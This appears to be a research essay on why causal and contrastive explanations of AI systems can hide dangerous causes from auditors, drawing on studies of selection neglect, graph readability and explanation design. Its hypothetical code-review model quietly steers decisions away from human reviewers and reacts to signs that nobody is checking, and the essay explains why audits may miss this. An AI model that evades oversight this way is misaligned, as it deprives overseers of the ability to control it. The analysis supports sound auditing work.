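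Asking students about the arguments they hadn't seen removed much of the bias. In the last experiment, half of the 149 students had to say, before predicting, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they seem to have failed to consider the other side until asked, rather than having a low opinion of it.

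One could similarly ask an auditor whether she expects the omitted causes to be more or less worrying than the displayed ones. She would have less basis for an answer than the students, who knew the facts of the dispute and could tell roughly what an opponent would say. An auditor may have no comparable background to help her guess at an omitted path.

### Numbers that stay off the screen

Legal arguments have no exact weight, so it is hard to say how far each student should have adjusted. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment in which the right correction could be calculated. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side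 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

In one round, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The mean answer was 119.4, about halfway between the two. In a control group, the program displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, which gave participants the same information. That group's mean answer was 109.8.

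Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate of a person who ignores the hidden numbers. Across eight rounds, the group with hidden numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. However, very few participants consistently made a partial correction. About half followed a reasonably stable approach from round to round, and 87 percent of these either corrected fully or did not correct at all. If auditors divide in the same way, two competent people could read the same explanation and reach quite different verdicts because only one of them thought about the causes it left out.

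Most participants who answered incorrectly could have done the calculation. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of several numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent answered correctly. In another version, the program chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants needed only to count each hidden number as 100, the overall average. Many again averaged only the numbers on the screen. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind.

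People were more likely to overlook the hidden numbers when the arithmetic was harder. Enke compared two versions in which every hidden number had to be a 70 if the first number was above 100, so the hidden numbers were equally easy to work out in both. In the simple version, every visible number above 100 was 130. In the complex one, participants might see 150, 104, 148 and 114. The error score averaged 0.13 in the simple version, which was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than in the complex one. Apparently, people who are busy with difficult visible material pay less attention to what is missing. Interpreting a dozen features in a language model is considerably harder than averaging four numbers, but Enke's participants did not have to do anything like it.

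A one-line hint to also pay attention to the numbers the program did not show reduced the mean error score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Participants who first completed six practice rounds, with feedback after each pair on the true average and what they would have earned, did no better afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had received the same selected numbers, but they mostly declined. A second reader may therefore be a weak safeguard in an audit if both readers work from the same display.

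Professional auditors have the advantage of more time. An audit lasts weeks, while these participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each round. Participants who took longer made smaller errors. If the extra time itself reduced the errors, about four more minutes per round would have taken a person from complete neglect to the correct answer. But Enke's participants knew the selection rule exactly and could calculate the expected value of every hidden number, which an auditor may be unable to do however much time she has.

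### When the sender prefers silence

Unlike a computer program that hides numbers, a person who withholds information can have an interest in the outcome. The unravelling argument predicts that people will be more suspicious of such a person, and that their suspicion will force the person to disclose the information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld.

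The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. A developer that has been through several audits could similarly learn which omissions auditors tend to question.

Selection can also mislead people when nobody is withholding anything. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others can observe look better than the projects on offer. A careful AI developer could unintentionally mislead an auditor in the same way. If its staff fix or discard suspicious-looking outputs and keep the rest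 as examples, more thorough screening makes the examples less representative of the system.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, so receivers might learn to be sceptical if they did. In Enke's experiment, six practice rounds with feedback were not enough. The difference may lie in the amount of feedback, or in having an opponent whose motives are easy to understand. Auditors can expect much less feedback than players in a laboratory, who find out within minutes whether they were right. If an approved AI system runs for a year without incident, the auditor still does not know whether the causes she never saw are harmless or have not yet been triggered.

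## How does the question asked decide which causes are shown?

An explanation can leave out a cause even when nobody has pruned it, because an answer only has to cover what the question asked. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had earlier causes, including the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis calls this whole structure the crash's causal history, and he argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. One person may blame the tyre and another the driver's drunkenness without disagreeing about what happened. They have picked different parts of the same history, perhaps because one wants to prevent the next crash and the other wants to know who was at fault.

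Nobody could state a whole causal history, so people need a way to indicate which part they want. They often do this by naming an alternative to what happened.

### Why this rather than that?

Someone who asks "Why did the system approve this request?" may want to know why the system didn't refuse the request, why it approved this request and not a similar one, or why the system made the decision instead of an employee. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the set of possibilities that a question has in view its contrast class. The set contains what happened and the foils, which are the alternatives to it. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, he argues that the word "explains" is radically dependent on context, so whether a fact explains an event depends on both what happened and what the listener wants to know.

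According to Lewis, the answer to a contrastive question should leave out any part of the causal history that the alternative would have shared. In his example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it is the wrong answer to this question.

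*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) builds on Germund Hesslow's account of how people select causes, in which they compare what happened with a case in which it did not and treat whatever the two cases share as background. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual explanation is that the bomb saved the lives that an invasion would have cost. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the explanation may be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The war with Japan was also necessary for the decision, but people leave it out of the first explanation because a conventional campaign would have been part of the same war.

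Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation works this way. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes three views: that all scientific explanations are contrastive, that none are, and that the dispute is only about words. For an audit, it is enough that many questions have a foil, stated or not, and that changing the foil can change the answer.

### Lipton's difference condition

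In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposes a more exact rule, usually called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, consisting of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones became ill. If Jones had it too, the condition fails and the explanation has to cite something else, although Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his illness. Lipton thinks Lewis's rule gives the wrong result here. It counts Smith's syphilis as an explanation even when both men had the infection, because Smith's syphilis would not have been a cause of Jones's paresis.

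The condition also shows how one event can have different explanations. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, when there was no drought. It cannot explain why India had a famine when an equally dry country did not. The reason might be that only the other country had stored enough food.

Lipton leaves open some difficulties that anyone building a contrastive explanation tool has to settle, including what counts as a "corresponding" event. Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. For a language model, the builder might have to decide whether a feature for "no reviewer on duty" corresponds to one for "reviewer on holiday". If the tool treats them as the same, they cancel out when one appears in the approved request and the other in the refused one, and the auditor sees neither.

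Another difficulty is that the condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, and a system cannot both approve and refuse the same request on the same occasion. Lipton suggests that people often use a second case as a substitute for what they really want to know, which is how things would have been different for Smith had he stayed healthy. Answering that question means reasoning from a changed effect back to its possible causes, and there is rarely one clear answer. A runner who won a race could have lost it by training less, sleeping badly or facing a faster rival. Similarly, there may be many ways a system could have come to refuse a request, and someone has to choose which to use for the comparison.

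### One approval and three foils

Suppose a new version of the software-review system can approve a requested change, refuse it, ask the author for more information or hand the decision to a human reviewer. It scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. Four causal paths add points to the scores.

| Causal path | Approve | Refuse | Ask for information | Hand to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
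| The change passed its tests | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The request explains its purpose | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The change affects payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A tendency to keep decisions away from reviewers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

If an auditor asks why the system approved the request rather than refusing it, the answer should be that the change passed its tests, which accounts for the whole 5-point gap between those options. If she asks why it approved the request rather than asking for more information, the answer is that the request explained its purpose, which accounts for the 3-point gap. Both answers are true, and each includes everything that made a difference between the two options being compared.

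Neither answer mentions the tendency to keep decisions away from reviewers, because it adds 4 points to all three options in those questions. But without it, approval would have scored 8 and handing the request to a reviewer would have scored 10, so a person would have decided. If this tendency is active on every request, the auditor could ask the same two questions about a thousand approvals without learning about it.

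The path supplies a third of approval's score, so a display that lists the largest causes first would include it. But the answer to a contrastive question leaves out whatever the output and the foil have in common, however large it is.

A different foil reveals the payments path. When the auditor asks why the system approved the request rather than handing it to a reviewer, the tendency contributes 4 points in favour of approval and the payments path contributes 2 against. Lipton also leaves open what an explanation should include when differences favour opposite outcomes. A tool that reported only what favoured approval would reveal the tendency, while one that reported both would also show that the system had detected a good reason to involve a person and that the tendency outweighed it.

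(Real networks seldom divide this neatly into paths that add points. If two paths interact, their joint effect may differ between the options even when neither path's separate effect does.)

### Does a satisfying explanation help an auditor?

Miller argues that explanations of AI should be contrastive and selective because people's own explanations are. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the foil shows what they expected and therefore what they may not understand. A contrastive answer is easier to take in than a long list of causes. It is also easier to produce because, as *Explainable AI* notes, the explainer can answer completely without knowing all the causes of the event. Miller adds that explanation is social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already seems to believe, and the most probable explanation is not always the best one for that listener.

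These advantages can be drawbacks in an audit. If a developer can answer correctly without knowing the other causes, a correct answer is no evidence that anyone has looked for them. If the auditor's foil comes from what she expected, her questions will tend to miss dangers she has never considered.

Lewis denies that pleasing the listener is a merit in itself. He imagines someone who thines that a good explanation of any current event must reveal a CIA plot. Lewis thinks an explainer should tell this person whether there was a plot. He counts the absence of a plot as explanatory information too, because it rules out one way the event could have come about. Auditors often want this kind of information, but it is much harder to supply than the name of a cause. A developer needs to find only one path to say truthfully that the tests affected a decision, but to say that no path responded to the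 absence of a reviewer, the developer must have searched well enough to find any such path.

An auditor also usually examines a single output to learn what the system is disposed to do, and Hilton argues that people reason differently about dispositions than about the causes of one event. In his example, Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. People given this kind of information mostly attribute the event to something about the occasion, though they would probably still think of Paul as a helpful person.

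Hilton traces the difference to two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described. People explain an event using the method of difference, which compares a case where the event happened with one where it did not. They use the method of agreement to judge a disposition, looking for what the cases where the event happened have in common. When Hilton asked people to judge dispositions, their answers closely fitted the method of agreement and gave little support to the method of difference.

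Judging whether a system is safe largely means judging its dispositions, so a contrastive explanation of one output may not answer the auditor's question. If she looked for what all the system's decisions had in common, she would find the tendency to avoid reviewers. But she would also find every harmless factor they share, such as whatever the system uses to read English, so she would still need a way to pick out the tendency.

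Contrastive questions can still improve an audit if the auditor chooses foils based on what they might expose. To look for the 3 percent path in the earlier example, she could submit the same request twice, once with signs that nobody would check the output and once without, and ask why the system reacted differently. The other, harmless causes would be the same both times and would mostly cancel out, leaving the 3 percent path as the likely explanation.

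This comparison cannot reveal a path that is active on every request, because both versions of the request would activate it. The auditor needs a foil from outside the system's ordinary behaviour, such as an earlier version of the model or the same model with the path disabled. Similarly, in the famine example, a lack of food reserves that is constant from year to year appears only in a comparison with another country. In either case, the person asking has to suspect a cause before choosing a foil that would reveal it.

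### Which causes do people pick?

When a question has no stated foil, people often compare what happened with what they consider normal. *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) describes a story in which an administrative assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen from the desk of a university department's receptionist, who later runs into a problem when an important message has to be written down. In one version of the story, only administrators may take the pens, while in the other, professors may too. People are more willing to call the professor's act a cause when it breaks the rule, although he does the same thing in both versions. McHugh calls this "abnormal inflation".

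This habit could help an auditor who judges a causal path by the rules the system should follow, because a path that keeps decisions away from reviewers would stand out as a violation. It could mislead her if she judges the path by what the system usually does, because a path that is active on every request would then seem normal.

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet and consider a patient with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent found the single disease a more satisfying explanation than the pair.

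That preference is reasonable if all three diseases are equally rare, so Lombrozo next told 144 students how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If having one disease does not affect the chance of having another, about 504 aliens would have both of the common diseases, so the pair is ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39 percent of the students who saw these figures chose the single disease.

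Another experiment with 108 students replaced the numbers with pictures of individual aliens, some visibly ill, so the students had to learn from experience how common each disease was.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease, numbers on paper | Chose the single disease, aliens on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
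| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Only 18 students saw each set of odds on paper and 27 on screen, so the individual percentages are rough. Overall, the paper results fit a group that gave the numbers about the right weight but started out believing the simpler explanation was roughly four times as likely as the other. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the reason. In the paper group, 69 percent could solve a similar probability problem when Lombrozo set it directly, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

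Choosing the simple explanation may also have affected what the students remembered. In the screen version, about 7 percent of the aliens had the single disease. When the odds were 1 to 2 against it, students who chose it anyway estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average, and those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent. Lombrozo thinks the choice probably caused the overestimate, because these students did not misjudge the other two diseases and the overestimate appeared only when the simple explanation was unlikely. An auditor who settles on one harmless cause could similarly remember it as more common in the system's outputs than it was.

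In the last experiment, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. When students had to work out the 73 themselves, 61 percent preferred the single disease, compared with only 17 percent when Lombrozo stated the figure. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without stating the figure, lowered the share only to 46 percent, which was not a significant change. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when the probability of the more complex explanation is hard to see.

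Scholars disagree about whether people are right to prefer simpler explanations. Van Fraassen finds it absurd to think that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated, and treats simplicity as a reason to use a theory rather than to believe it. Lombrozo points out that statisticians have a reason to favour simpler hypotheses, because complex ones can fit accidental details of the data and then predict new cases badly. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity to estimate probabilities they do not know. For instance, most diseases are rare, so a patient is generally more likely to have one than two.

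That reasoning applies poorly to the inside of a language model, where many causes act on every output. Lombrozo's students chose between rival explanations, whereas the causes in an AI explanation can all be real at once. The closest parallel is an auditor deciding whether one innocent cause fully explains a strange output or whether a second, more worrying cause also contributed. Lombrozo's results suggest that the auditor will lean towards the single cause unless told the probability of the combination.

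### Counterfactual explanations and "principal reasons"

Software often answers contrastive questions with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends these explanations for automated decisions because they don't require explaining how the model works. Ideally, the explanation changes the input as little as possible. But one decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and which one changes the input least depends on how the designer measures distance between inputs.

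Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns $30,000 a year and owes $10,000. The model would have approved her if she had earned $4,000 more or owed $2,000 less. The change in debt is smaller in dollars, but the change in income is smaller as a percentage of the current amount (13 percent versus 20 percent). Both explanations are true, and the designer's choice of measure determines which one the applicant receives.

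Now suppose the model would also have approved her, with the same income and debt, if she had lived across town. A designer might reasonably exclude addresses from the search for counterfactuals, since "move house" is poor advice for someone who wants a loan. An auditor checking whether the bank discriminates by neighbourhood would want to see that counterfactual first. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one, but they would help the auditor here only if the search included addresses.

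*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactual explanations with the older practice of stating principal reasons, which US law requires of lenders who turn down an applicant. Both kinds of explanation highlight a few features of the applicant and leave the rest of the model undisclosed, and both rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs may also reset her length of employment, which the model might count against her. Other assumptions are that the model will stay the same while she acts on the advice, and that increasing a favorable feature, such as income, never hurts her chances.

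The explanations also assume that the decision has only two possible outcomes. A lender may also be able to offer a smaller loan or a higher interest rate. Each alternative to refusal is a different foil, and the changes that would have led to a smaller loan may differ from those that would have led to full approval.

Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations give decision-makers unchecked power, because the lender chooses which features to highlight. Limiting the number of reasons adds to the problem. For many years, the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, set no fixed number but said that more than four reasons were unlikely to help the applicant. That may be sensible for someone deciding what to do next, but if a model's reliance on neighbourhood always ranks fifth, it will never appear in a notice that lists only the top four reasons.

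Most tools for producing counterfactuals are built for a narrower purpose than auditing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones, and local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Nearly all existing tools give local sufficient reasons. In the loan example, owing $2,000 less is a local sufficient reason because it would have been enough to change the result for this applicant. It doesn't show whether debt matters for anyone else.

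### Do contrastive explanations improve people's decisions?

Researchers have tested contrastive explanations on people making decisions, but not on people judging a system's safety. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues asked 80 online workers to check factual claims using a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who used the explanations were faster than those who used the search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

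The researchers then had the same model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed people both arguments. This reduced overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Showing them explanations and search results together gave no advantage over search results alone. The two-sided arguments are also not contrastive in Lipton's sense, because they make a case for each answer without identifying what made the model choose one over the other.

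Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used a foil in the stricter sense. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not make their decisions less accurate.

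A likely human choice could also be a useful foil in an audit, because it would direct attention to whatever the system does that a careful reviewer would not. However, this only works when the AI and the person choose differently. If both would approve a software change, the person because it is sound and the AI partly because nobody is checking, there is no difference to explain. To notice the AI's reason, an auditor would have to compare their reasons as well as their choices.

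## How much of a causal graph can a reader take in?

An auditor who does not want her findings to depend on her choice of question could ask to see all the causes at once. Researchers usually draw them as a causal graph, a diagram in which points (nodes) represent causes and effects, and arrows (edges) run from each cause to the things it influenced. A graph can in principle include every cause, but this only helps if the auditor can find a dangerous path among all the harmless ones.

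An auditor who wants to know whether signs of a lack of oversight contributed to the approval of a software change has to find the node for those signs. She then follows the arrows from it, choosing a branch at each fork, until she reaches the approval or a dead end. If several routes lead to the approval, she also has to compare them, remembering the earlier ones while she traces the next. Throughout, she has to see which way each arrow points. *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) notes that arrowheads show direction poorly in all but very simple graphs because they overlap.

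The number of routes through a graph grows much faster than the number of nodes. Suppose a graph has five layers of four nodes between the input and the output, and every node influences all the nodes in the next layer. It has 22 nodes and 72 edges, but 4⁵ = 1,024 routes from input to output. Nobody would check them one by one. If a tool prunes one node from each layer, it removes five nodes and about three quarters of the routes, leaving 243.

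### When do readers lose the path?

Edges can also be shown in a table called an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node and a filled cell wherever an edge joins two of them. No lines cross in a matrix, but readers have to follow a path with several steps from cell to cell. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared matrices with diagrams of nodes and lines on seven tasks, such as finding a named node, finding the node with the most connections and finding a path. Their random graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes. Above 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks. The exception was finding a path, which was consistently easier in a diagram.

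Larger experiments have since given diagrams somewhat better results. Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, asked 600 people online 17 questions about a network of either 20 or 50 people. Those who saw diagrams were more accurate and took about a fifth less time than those who saw matrices, although the advantage was smaller for the larger network. Both networks were sparse. The larger one had 71 edges, whereas the densest graphs in the 2004 experiment had 3,600 edges among 100 nodes. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, tested 864 people on networks of 258 and 332 nodes and got mixed results. In ten comparisons on questions about connections, people with diagrams were more accurate in five and less accurate in three.

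Nodes and arrows therefore seem a reasonable choice for tracing paths through a small graph, but few experiments show how large the graph can be. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments, three quarters of which used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Most of the rest let people look at a small part of a larger graph at a time. Huang, Eades and Hong (2009) ran one of the few experiments that measured mental effort, combining people's own ratings of effort with their performance. They concluded that even a graph of 25 nodes and 98 edges could overburden readers.

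*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested how large a graph people can read. The 22 participants, who had a background in computer science, saw 42 graphs of between 25 and 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. For each graph, they had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes and report how many nodes lay on it, or answer "unsure".

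| Edges per node | Smallest size at which more than half the answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges in a graph of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

The number of nodes readers could handle fell by half as the graphs became denser, but the limit always came at 200 to 300 edges. Capping a graph at 50 nodes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be readable. With six edges per node and 75 nodes or more, about 17 percent of answers were correct, which is what random guessing would produce.

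People also seem to have stopped trying. In the densest graphs, they did not take longer as the number of nodes increased, apparently because they soon saw that the task was too hard. Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured participants' pupils and electrical brain activity. Most of these signs of mental effort rose as the task became harder and then fell, even when "unsure" answers were excluded, so some people were apparently still giving answers after they had stopped looking properly. An auditor who reports finding nothing alarming in a very large graph may also have stopped looking properly.

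The brain recordings may also explain why large graphs are so demanding. On easy graphs, participants' brain activity resembled that of people navigating a space, as if they were judging route lengths by eye. On hard graphs, the activity was more consistent with working step by step while remembering the best path so far. This interpretation is tentative because no earlier study had recorded brain activity during this kind of task.

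Crossing lines make paths harder to follow. In an experiment by Helen Purchase on finding the shortest path, avoiding crossings mattered more than any other layout rule, according to Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*. But Bae and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people looking for tightly connected groups did worse with a layout that had fewer crossings, probably because the other layout drew those groups as familiar-looking clusters. In another of Purchase's experiments, eight layout methods gave similar results for a graph of 17 nodes and 29 edges, so layout may matter little for simple graphs.

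In the 2020 experiment, features of the whole graph, such as its size and total number of crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the shortest path. Colin Ware and others had earlier tested a narrower range of graphs and found that the number of steps on the path mattered most, followed by how straight it was. The difference suggests that a short, simple path can be easy to see in a small graph but hard to find among hundreds of unrelated edges. If so, each harmless cause that a developer adds for completeness makes the dangerous ones slightly harder to find.

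An auditor would have more time than these participants, who had at most a couple of hours for 45 graphs. She could also move nodes and highlight connections, which they could not, and have software find the shortest path between any two nodes. But the participants knew where the path began and ended, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown danger has to decide which of many paths are suspicious.

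Ren and colleagues report that intelligence analysts cut a network down to a manageable number of key people, typically about 20, and would seldom work with more than 50. Attribution graphs of language models can be much larger before pruning. When Ren and colleagues removed the graph and asked participants to estimate its size, the participants tended to guess too low. Readers may therefore underestimate how much of a graph they have not examined, even when all of it was on the screen.

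### The same network in different layouts

A causal graph's edges show which nodes influence which, but a person or program still has to decide where to put the nodes. McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997), in *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, showed 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of one network of 12 people. The students' views of its structure changed with the arrangement. They saw people near the centre as more prominent and people drawn close together as members of the same group. They were also more likely to see someone as a bridge between two others if that person's node was directly between theirs.

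McGrath and Blythe later found that layout also affected the practical conclusions people drew. They showed 133 business students a diagram of who gives advice to whom in a company's 14-person auditing team, then showed them the same network with new names and a new layout, presented as a different team. One layout put people with higher status higher up, and the other put the most prominent people in the middle. The students had to predict which team would be more likely to carry out a change successfully and explain why.

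Only 13 students answered that the teams were equal. Of those who chose the centred version, 16 mentioned that its members communicated more, compared with 2 who chose the vertical version. Six who chose the vertical version said that the formal boss played a key role, but none who chose the centred version did. The data were identical, so the students had inferred these differences from the layout. McGrath and Blythe conclude that a vertical layout can make any network look hierarchical, even though height is a reasonable way to show status.

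Where nodes are placed can also make readers more suspicious of a person. Rhodes, Harbison and colleagues (2017), in *Influencing Network Graph Perception and Judgment*, asked people to act as law enforcement analysts and rate how likely they would be to investigate one person in a graph of 104. Blue nodes marked known drug users. In some graphs, the blue nodes were drawn near that person's node but had no edge to it or to any of the person's direct contacts. Placing them nearby raised the average rating by about one point on a seven-point scale.

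A second experiment, with 185 people, found an effect of the same size when participants had to predict whether the person would start using drugs, adopt a political opinion or catch a disease. The effect was strongest when none of the person's own contacts was blue and weak when half of them were, so people seem to have relied on position mainly when the edges gave them little information. This was partly reasonable, because common layout methods tend to put connected nodes near each other. But participants did not know how the researchers had made these graphs, in which distance was misleading.

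In an AI audit, a layout program could make a harmless feature look suspicious by placing it beside one with an alarming label, or make a dangerous feature seem unimportant by placing it in a far corner. A check of the graph's faithfulness would find neither problem, because neither requires changing an edge or a label.

Some methods of reducing clutter can suggest paths that do not exist. Edge bundling merges edges that run in similar directions into a shared trunk. Suppose one edge runs from "the change affects payments" to "hand to a reviewer" and another from "the change passed its tests" to "approve". If both go through the same trunk, a reader cannot tell which start connects to which end, so four connections look possible when there are only two. The reader might conclude that the system weighed the risk to payments before approving the change, when that risk only favoured handing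 the change to a reviewer. Overlapping lines can create the same ambiguity in a graph without bundling, according to the 2018 survey.

### Six displays of a biased loan model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how the design of an explanation affects people's judgments of a biased AI model. The model recommended whether to give people loans, based on their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In one test set, it approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. Across eleven surveys, 818 people, most of them not experts in machine learning, each saw explanations of seven recommendations. One of the seven compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received different decisions.

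After each explanation, participants answered questions about which factors had influenced the model and in which direction, whether it was biased, and how much they trusted it. The first six surveys, with 438 people, compared six displays from widely used software. Four used colours, bars or numbers to show how much each factor had counted for or against the loan. People had to infer this from the other two, one of which graphed how the recommendation would change with each factor, while the other gave a set of rules. People who saw the first four displays averaged 39.0 on the comprehension test, compared with 23.5 for those who saw the other two.

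People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias accounted for almost all of this relationship. People who understood more saw more bias, and those who saw more bias trusted the model less. Apart from that, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. Because the model really was biased, the lower trust was mostly appropriate.

These correlations could have had other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled experiments. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

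| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit statements of each factor's influence | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changed the display so that bias was harder to perceive | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last experiment, both groups saw the same biased model and understood it almost equally well. One group had a simplified display without numbered axes. The other group's display had the axes, and graphs that appeared when people moved the mouse over a factor and showed how changing that factor would change the recommendation. The people with the graphs perceived less bias in the model and trusted it more. Nothing in their display was false, and it contained more information than the simplified one.

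Making the model fairer raised trust about twice as much as changing the display did. That is somewhat reassuring, because it means that people responded to the model's behaviour as well as to its presentation. But in an audit, only the first kind of change should affect the verdict. The first experiment also shows that the amount of information is a poor guide to its effect. Adding explicit values made people see more bias, whereas adding graphs of alternative outcomes made them see less. (The last experiment changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much was due to the graphs and how much to the axes.)

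Participants also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. An external auditor might have less personal stake. But she might not know when she has misread a display, since the correlation between how well participants thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33.

The experiments probably made the fault easier to notice than it would be in most audits. Discrimination by sex is a familiar problem, and "sex" was one of only five factors on the screen. Some participants considered the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. A path that responds to signs that the model is not being checked might appear under an unfamiliar label among hundreds of others. The researchers also measured trust with questionnaires, so they did not establish whether the display would change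 people's decisions about using the model. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which a chart's design affected whether people inferred causation.

### How large should the graph be?

An auditor finds a dangerous path only if the graph includes it and she notices it. A larger graph is more likely to include the path, but she is less likely to notice it there. Her chance of finding the path is the chance that the graph includes it multiplied by the chance that she notices it when the graph includes it. Suppose, as before, that 20 percent of models have such a path, and that she never mistakes a harmless path for a dangerous one. The probabilities of including and noticing the path are invented.

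| Size of graph | Chance that it includes the path | Chance that she notices an included path | Chance that she finds the path | Probability of danger if she finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 16.2% |
| 60 nodes | 60% | 50% | 30% | 14.9% |
| 150 nodes (complete) | 100% | 15% | 15% | 17.5% |

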